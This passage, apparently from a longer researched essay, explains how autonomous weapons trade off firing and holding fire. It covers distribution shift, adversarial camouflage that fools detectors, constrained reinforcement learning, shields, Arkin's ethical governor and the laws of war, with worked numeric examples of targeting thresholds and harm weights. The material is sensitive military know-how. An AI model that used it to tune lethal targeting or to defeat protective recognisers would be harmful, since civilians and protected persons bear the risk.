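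More varied training images should help, but large, representative military datasets are often too expensive or impossible to collect, and models trained on synthetic images may do worse on real ones (*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, 2026). *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) addresses one gap by using generative AI to add camouflage to pictures of 15 types of military vehicle. Images from the new place also help. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) used them to adapt detectors of vehicles in aerial photographs, and improved a standard detection score by 4–23% over training on the original place alone.

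Testing can introduce its own bias. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon that developers train on many landscapes but test only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time the developers adjust the weapon after a test, they fit it a little better to Europe, so it may get worse in the tropics even though its training included them.

### Deception by an enemy

Distribution shift is usually accidental, but an enemy will look for conditions in which a weapon makes mistakes. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) cites earlier research in which specially designed patterns on clothing, vehicles or equipment made detectors miss their targets much more often under realistic viewing conditions. The paper's own patterns look more like ordinary camouflage, but it does not claim they would hide anything in the field.

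An error rate from ordinary tests can be badly misleading once somebody is trying to cause errors. If the 99% classifier has a blind spot, it may rarely come up by chance, but an enemy who finds it will exploit it with every drone.

Caution can become a weakness too. If a gun holds fire whenever a track looks unfamiliar, the enemy has a reason to send unfamiliar drones. But if it fires whenever it is unsure, cheap decoys can use up its ammunition and it is more likely to shoot bystanders, so no firing threshold solves both problems.

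One response is to train for the worst case. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe methods in which a second learner controls the conditions in the simulator and is trained to lower the policy's reward, while the policy is trained to keep it high. In the truck example, if the second learner can set the share of civilian trucks anywhere between 2% and 20%, firing is worth −12 in the worst case, and the policy learns not to fire at any truck. If the designers cap the share at 5%, firing is still worth 4.5 in the worst case, and the policy fires at every truck. The method protects against the conditions the designers included, and the weapon holds fire more often as they include more of them.

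### When a second look is worth the delay

In most of the examples so far, holding fire has been worth 0, but a missile keeps coming while the weapon does nothing.

Suppose a track is either a missile heading for a ship or a friendly aircraft, and that losing the aircraft and taking a missile hit each count for −100. If the ship fires at once, it destroys whatever is there 90% of the time. A second look settles what the track is, but the delay cuts the chance of stopping a missile to 70%. When half of such tracks are missiles:

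- Fire now: 0.5 × 0.1 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0.9 × (−100) = −50
- Look again, and fire only at a missile: 0.5 × 0.3 × (−100) = −15
- Never fire: 0.5 × (−100) = −50

The second look is clearly worth the delay in this case. But if 95% of such tracks are missiles, as they might be in the middle of a raid, firing now is the best choice. It is worth −14, compared with −28.5 for looking again and −95 for never firing. With these numbers, firing now becomes better than looking again once the chance of a missile rises above about 82%.

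The time left also matters. A two-second look uses little of it when a sea-skimming missile has just come over the horizon, but could use most of it once a fast missile is within range of a last-ditch gun. A sensible design therefore does its looking early.

A second look also has to supply new information. In the base-rate example, about 10 of the 20 flagged tracks are hostile. If a different sensor with the same error rates checks all 20, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it will confirm nearly all the hostile tracks and an average of about 0.1 harmless tracks. About 99% of the confirmed tracks will then be hostile. If the second look runs the same classifier on the same image, it will flag all 20 again.

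The cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down a US Navy jet, and a command investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment lay behind the error, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in what US Central Command called an apparent friendly-fire incident, and all six crew members ejected safely, NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* reports. Iran was firing missiles and drones at several Gulf countries at the time, and NDTV suggests that air-defence crews in that position don't want to second-guess an incoming threat.

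The opposite error may have happened at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites preliminary reports that defenders may have taken an enemy drone for an American one returning to base. None of these reports attributes an error to a learned policy, so they don't settle whether a machine would have done better, but they show that neither firing nor holding fire is a safe default.

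Some weapons can withdraw instead of attacking on weak evidence. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes a drone that normally combines its own visual identification with a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, its visual identification alone may not justify an attack, and it may have to withdraw. The paper's reason is that an identification provides little justification if it is correct only by luck. For example, a soldier who assumes a wounded man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him may be right, but only by luck, since the organisation also treats combatants.

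If an attacking drone withdraws, the only loss may be a missed target. A gun defending a ship can't withdraw from a missile, so its designers have to decide beforehand how likely it must be that a track is hostile before the gun fires. They also have to make that threshold drop as the time for another look runs out.

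## Hard limits on what a weapon may do

In most of the choices described so far, a large enough gain could outweigh any harm. A *constraint* is a limit on behaviour that designers keep separate from the reward, intending that no gain can outweigh it. But the usual way of training a system to respect a constraint turns the limit back into a penalty that is weighed against gains.

### A price and a cap

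Suppose the gun defending a town can fire at a drone now, or wait until the drone has passed the busiest streets.

| | Chance of stopping the drone | Chance of harming a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Fire now | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Wait | 0.7 | 0.002 |

If stopping the drone adds 1 point and harming a civilian subtracts λ points, firing now has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.02λ and waiting has one of 0.7 − 0.002λ. These are equal when λ = 0.2 / 0.018, or about 11.1. The gun therefore fires now if the designers count one harmed civilian as equal to 10 stopped drones, and waits if they count one as equal to 12. The switching point rises with the points for stopping the drone. If the drone carries a bomb and stopping it adds 3 points, the gun fires now whenever λ is below about 33.

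Suppose the designers instead rule out any act with more than a 0.01 chance of harming a civilian. This cap rules out firing now, however many points stopping the drone earns. It would still rule out firing if the drone were about to kill fifty people, many of whom would presumably want the gun to fire. Choosing a cap is therefore as much a value judgement as choosing a penalty for harming civilians.

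### How a limit on average harm becomes a price

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form of the constrained problem:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward, C(π) is its expected total harm and d is the limit. Developers often solve it by training the policy to maximise

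J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The *multiplier* λ starts low. After each round, the training software adds a small multiple of C(π) − d to it, but never lets it fall below 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the multiplier grows while the policy exceeds its budget, so the penalty for unsafe behaviour keeps rising.

With the gun and a limit of 0.01, firing now exceeds the limit by 0.01 and waiting stays 0.008 below it. Suppose the software multiplies these differences by 100 and adds the result to the multiplier each round. The multiplier starts at 0, so the gun fires now, and each round of firing raises the multiplier by 1. At 12, the gun switches to waiting, which lowers the multiplier by 0.8 a round. After two rounds of waiting, the multiplier is 10.4 and the gun switches back to firing now. The policy keeps switching this way and fires now in 4 of every 9 rounds.

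The best policy under this limit fires immediately 44% of the time, at random, and waits otherwise. Its average harm is exactly 0.01, although firing immediately carries twice the permitted harm. It stops 79% of the drones, compared with 70% for waiting every time. Kushwaha and colleagues confirm that the best policy for a constrained problem may have to randomise.

So a limit on average harm still works by putting a weight on harm. Kushwaha and colleagues call this weight, the multiplier, the "price" of violating the constraint, and *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) similarly describes the method as relaxing a hard constraint into a soft one. Unlike with an ordinary penalty, people choose the limit and the software finds the weight. This is an advantage because a commander or a lawyer can discuss "at most one civilian harmed per hundred engagements" more easily than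 a weight of 11.1.

The switching can itself cause problems. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports that policies often break the limit partway through training, as harm and the multiplier rise and fall, and proposes a different way of updating the multiplier to address this. In the example, if the developers freeze the policy when the multiplier is 10.8, the gun will always fire immediately.

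An average can also hide where the harm falls. Suppose half of the gun's engagements take place over open water, where there is nobody to hurt. The gun can then fire immediately in every engagement over the town, and its average harm is still only 0.01. An average can also hide rare disasters. One engagement in 10,000 that kills a hundred people gives the same average as one in 100 that kills one person. Designers can instead limit the average harm in, for example, the worst thousandth of engagements, which is 10 deaths in the first case and 1 in the second. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that such limits usually need specialised training methods.

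### Shields

A limit that must hold at every step is harder to learn, so developers often leave it to a *shield*, a separate component that blocks forbidden actions, like the one that kept Dargasz's delivery agent from pushing people off the bridge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. The shield can come before the policy and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the policy and replace its choice only if that choice is unsafe. With either shield, the gun under a 0.01 cap never fires now, instead of doing so 44% of the time.

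A good shield has to intervene before a forbidden outcome becomes unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge. Likewise, a loitering munition that must not hit a street with people in it has to break off its dive while it can still pull up. To work out which actions are safe, the shield's builders treat the surroundings as an opponent in a game. The shield permits an action only if the system can still avoid every forbidden state afterwards, whatever the opponent does.

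This gives a guarantee that holds however badly the policy has learned, provided the builders' model of the surroundings includes everything that could really happen. The model may otherwise be crude. If it assumes that nobody moves faster than 3 metres a second, a cyclist can break the guarantee.

The check also takes time. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) points out that a shield computed in advance for every situation needs a huge database, and that looking up answers in it can cause significant delays. The paper's own shield works while the system is running and analyses only the situations the system could reach in the near future. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey of such methods, notes that one approach has no worst-case guarantee on computing time. A weapon with two seconds per target would need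 such a guarantee, or a rule for what to do if the check does not finish in time.

Even if a weapon never exceeds its risk limit on any single action, its total risk can grow large. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves that if each permitted action carries a risk of at most r, the risk over n actions is at most 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.01 and 100 actions, that bound is about 63%. A gun could stay within its limit in every engagement and still be more likely than not to harm somebody within a hundred of them, so designers who care about the total risk have to limit that as well.

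### When the estimate of harm is wrong

Penalties and caps both rely on an estimate of harm. Suppose the gun's camera misses most people under market awnings, so the gun estimates the chance of harm from firing now at 0.004 when it is really 0.02. Its estimate for waiting is correct.

The cap of 0.01 no longer stops the gun from firing immediately. A penalty weight of 20, which looked cautious, doesn't stop it either, because firing immediately seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.82 and waiting 0.7 − 0.04 = 0.66. With either method, the gun fires at twice the risk the designers meant to allow.

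With a penalty above 100, the gun would still wait despite this error, because firing now looks slightly riskier, whereas a cap treats all options below it alike. But if the estimate falls to 0.002, the options look equally risky and no penalty, however high, would make the gun wait.

Overestimating harm can also leave the gun with no permitted option. If it estimates the harm from waiting at 0.012, the cap excludes both options and the gun does nothing while the drone flies on. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state and suggest that the system could abort or hand over to manual control. That is sensible for the taxiing aircraft they studied, but a gun with two seconds left probably can't do either usefully.

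Constrained training has the same weakness at an earlier stage, because it can only limit harm that the simulator records. The Swiss dogfight simulator has no civilians, so a limit on harm to civilians would leave the multiplier at 0 and have no effect on training.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for putting hard limits on a weapon is the *ethical governor*. Ronald Arkin, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Georgia Tech, developed it with colleagues, using funding from the US Army Research Office. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons, much like a shield behind the policy.

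The robot can attack only if people have authorised lethal force, somebody has accepted responsibility for it and there is a military need. The governor then makes four checks, in this order:

1. **Identification.** The perception software labels the target and gives a degree of certainty. If this falls below a threshold set for the mission, the robot can't attack, though it may manoeuvre for a better look.
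2. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares the situation with a stored list of bans. Some come from the laws of war, and changing those requires special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for the mission. A single match blocks the attack.
3. **Obligations.** At least one order must require the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Otherwise the robot holds fire.
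4. **Proportionality.** The governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries different release positions. It discards any position that breaks a ban and picks the one with the least expected damage to people and buildings. If the damage is still too high for a target of that importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot holds fire.

When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which rule was responsible, so that the planning software or the operator can try something else.

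To make these checks, the governor needs data on what the target is, where the hospitals and cemeteries are, how many people are nearby, how far each weapon's blast reaches and how important the target is on a scale from 1 to 5. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption of their research.

The governor was demonstrated only in simulation, with an armed drone that by default attacked every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The drone had identified them with confidence and was allowed to attack in that area, but the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

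In the other scenario, a convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would destroy the convoy and spare both buildings, but might kill the people in the taxi. The hospital was on the list of bans, so no military gain could justify hitting it, but no ban covered the people in the taxi, and the governor counted them only as a number in its damage estimate. That estimate used hypothetical weapon statistics and a hypothetical table of acceptable damage.

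The demonstration shows that a program can apply such a list in a fixed order and explain its refusals, but not how often the governor would be right on a real battlefield, where it wouldn't be given the facts. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Department of Defense would use the system.

### Whether a machine could obey the law better than a soldier

Arkin argues that machines built this way could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. But slides from a Tufts University course quote him as saying that he doesn't expect an unmanned system to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield".

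One of his main reasons is that a robot has no need to protect itself. Frightened soldiers sometimes shoot civilians because they believe they are under attack. Designers can program a robot to let itself be destroyed rather than risk a civilian's life, which few soldiers could do. He concedes that nothing guarantees designers will do this.

This argument is strong for an uncrewed drone that searches for targets but much weaker for a gun defending a ship. A delay in firing the gun puts the crew at risk, and designers can't treat the crew as expendable. The fastest autonomous weapons are mostly used for this kind of defense.

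*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) raises several objections to governors in general. Like any list of excluded acts, a governor covers only what its developers foresaw. Simple contradictions between rules can also make it hard to guarantee anything about behaviour. Distinction and proportionality are themselves hard to assess, so it is hard to derive constraints from them. According to Nallur, no known governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportional.

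Arkin's prototype does produce a proportionality judgement, but it does so by looking up two scores in a table, and somebody has to supply the scores and defend the table. The remaining objections do less to weaken his comparison of robots with soldiers, since soldiers also face unforeseen situations and conflicting rules. Nobody has tested the comparison itself, and a simulation in which objects are already identified for the robot can't show whether it is right.

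### A weapon that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think Arkin's design is too ambitious. They call it the most advanced prototype of "maximally-just" autonomy, in which the machine reasons about everything that is ethically permissible, including what it ought to attack. They propose a minimal version, MinAI, in which people choose the target as they do now and the weapon can only abort the attack. It aborts if it unexpectedly detects a red cross or other protected symbol, a protected site, a sign of surrender, or people who are out of the fight.

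Their examples include a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it, and a missile that strikes a Red Cross facility. In each case, somebody acted on old or incomplete information, and the last chance to detect the mistake was through the weapon itself.

The main argument for the minimal version is that its errors don't add new attacks on civilians. If MinAI misses a red cross, the weapon does what it would have done without MinAI. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, an attack that should have gone ahead fails. A machine that weighs conflicting interests could, as Galliott and Scholz put it, actively introduce fatal errors.

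That argument is persuasive for a bomb aimed at a bridge, as long as commanders don't approve riskier strikes because they trust the weapon to abort. It is less persuasive for autonomous weapons that must act within seconds. Galliott and Scholz rely on the normal targeting process to control the remaining risks, but an autonomous weapon picks its own targets, so controlling those risks depends more on the weapon. In missile defence, wrongly aborting can also lead to deaths.

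MinAI also protects only what it can recognise. A symbol detector may recognise a red cross on a hospital roof, but it would not protect a family in a car with no symbol. It would not protect the people in Arkin's simulated taxi either, though Arkin's governor at least counted them.

### Enemies who paint red crosses

An obvious way to defeat MinAI is to paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already illegal and might even help the attacker, because the marked site can be checked against the Red Cross's records. A cross that doesn't match is evidence that the site deserves attention, and surveillance can then watch for more false crosses.

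They also limit MinAI to protected objects that the planners didn't expect. If the planners already know about a cross and have concluded that it is fake, the weapon doesn't abort. This deals with the ammunition store, but MinAI then offers no protection against planners who knowingly target a real hospital. The weapon keeps a log, so investigators could at least find out afterwards.

Checking records works when there are hours or days before a strike, but a gun facing an attacking drone with a red cross on its wing has only seconds to accept or reject the symbol. Accepting it would give every attacker an easy disguise, while rejecting it would remove the protection the symbol is meant to provide.

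An enemy could also try to fool the recogniser with a pattern that it classifies as a red cross but people can't see, or with marks that stop it recognising a real one. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which camouflage resembling ordinary wear made a classifier mistake every stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Other researchers repeated the test with a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene, and it recognised the stop sign every time. Galliott and Scholz find it hard to imagine a trick that works at every distance, angle and light level, but conclude that the question needs more research. They want developers to share their code and images so that others can find weaknesses, although this would also let an enemy practise attacks.

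### Duties written in logic

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews attempts to make reinforcement-learning agents behave ethically. Of the papers it analyses, 22 changed the reward function and only 3 used constrained or safe reinforcement learning. Few teams shared a test setting, and most compared their agent with one that had no ethics, so there is little evidence about which approach works better.

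Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the reward only for the agent's mission and write its duties separately in deontic logic, a formal language for obligation and permission. For example, an agent might have a duty to ensure at least a 0.5 probability of reaching its goal without falling into a pit. Their algorithm then improves the policy step by step, considering only policies that satisfy the duty.

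The method provably reaches a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes can't improve, though a very different policy might be better. It was illustrated on small sample problems. It considers only policies that always take the same action in the same situation, so the gun could not satisfy a limit of 0.01 by choosing at random to fire now 44% of the time.

Even with logic, somebody has to choose the numbers, such as whether a weapon ought to avoid ambulances with probability 0.99 or 0.9999. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive such thresholds from component failure rates and a broader argument about what is acceptable. If the duty covers a whole mission, averaging over town and open water can hide harm, as it did with the multiplier.

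### What a proof covers

Programmers can make mistakes when they write rules. Nallur describes a humanoid robot whose developers encoded Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as penalties of different sizes, and warns that a single typo could have reversed the robot's priorities. *Formal verification*, which uses mathematics to prove that a system has some property, can catch such errors.

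One form of it, *model checking*, examines every situation in a mathematical model. Suppose a drone's decision depends on three yes-or-no inputs: whether it has detected an ambulance, whether it has identified a hostile vehicle and whether it has contact with its operator. The checker goes through all eight combinations and reports any in which the drone fires although it has detected an ambulance. If there are none, that is a proof, which no number of successful test flights could provide. Thirty such inputs would give about a billion combinations, so engineers have to keep the model simple.

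Nallur reports that in 2016 researchers used model checking to verify that any plan an autonomous aircraft selected would raise no ethical concerns or, failing that, as few as possible. Nallur objects that the method is unsuitable for open, changing environments because it assumes a single context foreseen by the designers and a single applicable plan.

The proof also covers only what the drone has detected, so a drone that mistakes an ambulance for a cargo truck can fire at it without violating the verified rule.

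Scarbro and colleagues try to include such perception mistakes in the guarantee. Their perception software outputs a set of possibilities large enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it would be safe for everything in the set. A weapon with this shield would hold fire on a vehicle that might be either a cargo truck or an ambulance. In a simulation of taxiing aircraft, the chance of reaching an unsafe state was lower with this shield than with one that treated perception as always correct.

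The 95% figure is an average over everything the software classifies. If only 2% of vehicles are ambulances, the software could leave "ambulance" out of the set for every ambulance and still be right 98% of the time. The figure also holds only if the calibration data resemble the situations in which the software later operates.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates a separate error rate for each kind of situation and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose a test on 100 ambulances finds that a classifier mistakes 2 for cargo trucks. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Suppose also that 5% of the vehicles on a road are ambulances and the rest are cargo trucks, which the classifier always labels correctly. A vehicle labeled a cargo truck then has about a 0.1% chance of being an ambulance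 at the measured error rate, but nearly 0.4% at the worst plausible one. If the designers forbid firing when that chance exceeds 0.2%, a shield that used the measured rate would allow the shot, while one that used the worst plausible rate, as the paper's does, would block it.

In four simulated case studies, Scarbro and Mangal found that their approach was safer than the best existing alternatives. The version with a full guarantee could handle only the smaller problems, and a faster version could handle larger ones but doesn't have the same guarantee. Scarbro and Mangal also assume that the designers know exactly how the system and its surroundings respond to each action, which is reasonable for a taxiing aircraft but not for an enemy. The guarantee holds only while the true error rates stay within the estimated ranges. If all 100 ambulances in the test were clean and photographed by day,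 the estimated range may not cover the error rate for muddy ambulances at night.

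## Whether the laws of war can be turned into something learnable

The laws of war protect ambulances, civilians, soldiers who have stopped fighting, and bystanders near a lawful target. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Many of these rules also bind countries that never joined the treaty, such as the United States, because they are customary law.

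To follow one of these rules, a weapon would have to observe some facts, predict others and make a comparison. To learn the rule from examples, it would also need labels that somebody can check.

| Rule | Observe | Predict | Compare | What people can label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | What an object is, what a person is doing | Whether that will still be true at impact | The evidence with the remaining doubt | Types of object, visible acts |
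| Surrender and wounds | Gestures, injuries, movement | Whether the person can and will fight on | Signs of giving up with signs of attack | Familiar gestures, visible injuries |
| Proportionality | People and buildings near the target | Civilian harm, military advantage | Harm with advantage | Casualties, if somebody counts them |
| Precautions | Available weapons, targets and moments | Harm from each option | The options with each other | Which option did less harm in a simulator |

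The law places these duties on people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, while acknowledging other views. On this reading, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make. The commander would still have this duty if the weapon had learned the rules, but would have better grounds for expecting its strikes to be lawful.

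### Distinction

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

Labels work best for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars, because the labels stay accurate over time. But a classifier may correctly recognise a tank that is already burnt out, and destroying it again would gain nothing.

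Other objects are military objectives only for a while. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. If a bus carries soldiers for one hour of a ten-hour day, a classifier that sees only the outside can learn only that the bus is military 10% of the time. It would help if annotators labeled the moments when armed soldiers get on and off instead of labeling the vehicle. A system could then keep track of the bus's status, but only if it watched all day, since a system that arrived at noon could have missed soldiers boarding earlier.

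People's status can change just as quickly. Civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who fires a mortar from ten to eleven, then goes back to his field for good, is a lawful target during that hour but not at noon. Annotators could label the firing, but a weapon that attacked him at noon because it recognised his face from the earlier firing would break the rule, even if it identified him correctly.

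Sometimes annotators can't classify an act from what they see. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft is direct participation in hostilities if it's meant to help the enemy, but not if it's for personal gain. Both thefts could look identical on video, and annotators could learn the motive only from an investigation.

This is still the yes-or-no question that Schuller describes, but it would be hard even without clutter, because a perfect camera in an empty street would record the same video in both cases.

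Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. It gives no percentage, so designers must choose how much certainty to require. If they leave this to the reward function, the required certainty falls as the target becomes more valuable. In the truck example, raising the reward for a military target from +10 to +50 would lower the required certainty from 91% to 67%. The article makes no exception for important targets, so a fixed threshold, kept separate from the reward, is closer to its wording.

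### Surrender and wounds

Article 41 protects soldiers who are out of the fight (*hors de combat*) because they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

The article protects an unconscious soldier with a rifle across his chest, but not one with a broken leg who is taking aim. Holding a weapon therefore doesn't determine whether a wounded soldier is protected, and a classifier that treats everyone with a rifle as a target misclassifies the unconscious man. A conscious fighter who is crawling with one hand on his rifle is harder to judge, because the system has to predict whether he is trying to surrender and get treatment or to reach cover and shoot.

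Records of past fights could supply only some of the labels for that prediction. If a soldier held fire, the record may show whether the wounded man then attacked, but nobody knows what the wounded man would have done if the soldier fired first. Soldiers presumably fired more often at men who looked dangerous, so labels would be missing mainly for the cases where the prediction matters most.

Surrender has no agreed signal. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. Annotators from two allied armies could therefore label the same image differently.

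Some soldiers will surrender in ways that no annotator has seen. A man alone in a trench might take off his helmet, sit down and turn his back to a drone. A person could probably guess that he is surrendering, but a classifier trained on raised hands and white flags might detect only an enemy soldier in a trench. Familiar gestures can also mislead it. The ICRC warns that a soldier who puts down a weapon and raises his hands may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

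Article 41 protects anyone the attacker recognises, or *should* recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. Poor sensors therefore seem a weak excuse for whoever chose to rely on them. Article 40 separately bans fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that using a swarm that can't recognise surrender could break this ban too, because commanders could expect it to strike many soldiers who were already out of the fight.

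Enemies may also fake surrender. The Protocol bans pretending to surrender in order to kill, though it allows camouflage and decoys. A few fake surrenders in training could teach a weapon to shoot at soldiers who are really surrendering, if the training penalizes losing the weapon but not shooting them.

### Parachutes and air ambulances

A less familiar protection matters more to fast weapons, which mostly fire at things in the air. Article 42 forbids attacks on a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress, but it doesn't protect airborne troops. In either case, the target looks like a person under a canopy, though an aircraft breaking up just beforehand is good evidence that the person is escaping from it. The Swiss dogfight simulator has no parachutes, so a policy trained there can't learn the difference.

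The rules for medical aircraft depend on who controls the ground below. Over enemy-held territory, a medical aircraft is fully protected only if the enemy has agreed to the flight beforehand. If it strays there without that agreement and the enemy recognises it, the enemy must make all reasonable efforts to order it to land, or to protect itself in some other way, and to give the aircraft time to comply before attacking. The two sides can also exchange flight plans and means of identification, so a weapon could look up some medical aircraft instead of learning what they look like.

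A gun with two seconds per target can't order an aircraft to land and wait for it to obey. An absolute ban on firing at air ambulances is stricter than the law but much simpler to encode. An enemy could abuse the ban by disguising military aircraft as ambulances, just as it could misuse a painted red cross.

### Proportionality

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Article 51 prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

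Armed forces estimate the harm beforehand, a process called *collateral damage estimation*. Suppose a command post stands next to a house where six people live. There is a 50% chance that they are all at home, and if they are, the blast has a 50% chance of killing each of them. The forecast is 0.5 × 6 × 0.5 = 1.5 deaths.

A program could learn to make such forecasts, and engineers can check them against the number of people killed. But the death toll doesn't show whether 1.5 expected deaths were excessive for that command post. Someone has to label that separately, for instance officers who judge many cases.

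The rule concerns the harm the attacker expected. If the attacker expected a strike on a trivial target to kill twenty people, the strike is unlawful even if the building turned out to be empty.

According to the ICRC, attackers must consider all reasonably foreseeable effects of an attack, however distant or delayed. If an attacker could have foreseen that hospital patients would die hours after a strike cut the power, those deaths count in full. Designers would have to subtract the forecast harm from the weapon's reward at the moment of firing, so that discounting for delay couldn't shrink it.

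### Whether lives and military advantage share a scale

Even with perfect forecasts of harm and advantage, the system still has to compare them. One argument holds that no reward function can do this properly:

1. A reward function ranks options by one total, so civilian harm and military advantage must enter it as numbers on the same scale.
2. Numbers on the same scale imply an exchange rate. For any advantage, some number of deaths exactly cancels it out.
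3. There is no correct exchange rate between the two. Nothing about a bridge makes it worth four lives instead of five.
4. So the system learns whatever rate its designers chose, which isn't the legal rule.

Schuller gives two extreme cases. Most military leaders would agree that killing one enemy soldier on the roof of an orphanage doesn't justify bombing it. But an army that refused any attack that might kill one civilian would be sure to lose. He thinks people will argue endlessly about where to draw the line between these extremes, but he doesn't conclude that a reasonable standard is impossible. Even if the third premise is true, a system could still learn the extreme cases, which are part of the legal rule.

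Designers can also use a range of rates instead of a single one. Suppose destroying a target is worth 10 points, and reasonable officers would subtract between 5 and 50 points for each expected civilian death.

| Expected deaths | Subtracted at the lowest rate | Subtracted at the highest rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | Acceptable at every rate |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | Depends on the rate |
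| 3 | 15 | 150 | Excessive at every rate |

A cautious weapon would fire only in the first case. This partly answers the argument, because the weapon can act without anyone deciding which officer is right. But somebody still has to choose the range and decide that the target is worth 10 points.

### Limits set by a commander

Another reply is that commanders already make these comparisons. Schuller observes that armed forces left the decision to them and rarely second-guessed it, so nobody needed a precise standard. A commander who would accept three expected deaths for a particular target, but not five, could set a limit of four before launching the weapon. The weapon would then only have to forecast deaths, and the commander would still judge what is excessive.

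The counterargument is that military advantage can change during an operation. Suppose an enemy column is about to cross a bridge at six in the morning. The commander sets a limit of four expected deaths and launches a loitering munition. By nine, the column has crossed, and destroying the bridge would gain almost nothing. Even one death might now be excessive, but the munition's limit is still four.

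The commander could set the limit to expire at seven, or to drop to zero once the column has crossed. This works for changes that somebody foresees and the munition can detect. The objection is weak for a ship's gun, because the advantage of stopping a missile hardly changes in the minute before it arrives, but it is much stronger for a weapon that searches a city for hours.

There is also disagreement about how much counts as one attack. Eleven states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, hold that the advantage should be assessed for the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those on the radars of one air-defence system, but insists that the attack have defined limits.

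In a reward function, this legal disagreement becomes a choice about when to award points. Suppose destroying one of five radars earns 1 point by itself, destroying all five opens a flight path worth 20, and the expected civilian harm from each strike subtracts 2. If the designers score each strike separately, each one scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the weapon does not fire. If they score the operation as a whole, the total is 20 − 10 = 10, so the weapon attacks all five.

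### Precautions

Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Under Article 57, they must verify the target as far as feasible, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. They must warn civilians unless circumstances don't permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one that puts civilians in the least danger.

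The duty to choose the target that endangers civilians least is probably the easiest of these rules to learn. Suppose destroying either of two railway bridges would stop the same train, and the forecasts are 4 civilian deaths at one and 0.5 at the other. The military advantage is the same, so the system only has to compare the forecast deaths. A simulator can supply the training labels.

The word "feasible" makes the other duties harder. It means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. A system deciding whether a ten-second delay is feasible may have to weigh a civilian's safety against the risk that the enemy shoots first.

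An autonomous weapon can't take some precautions itself. The ICRC argues that an attacker can't use the weapon's speed as an excuse for not taking a precaution. If another weapon would have allowed a warning, or given a person time to stop the strike, the law may require the attacker to use that weapon instead. A policy that only aims and fires can't learn to choose another weapon, so the commander must make this decision. This choice rarely arises with an incoming missile, because a slower defence would usually fail.

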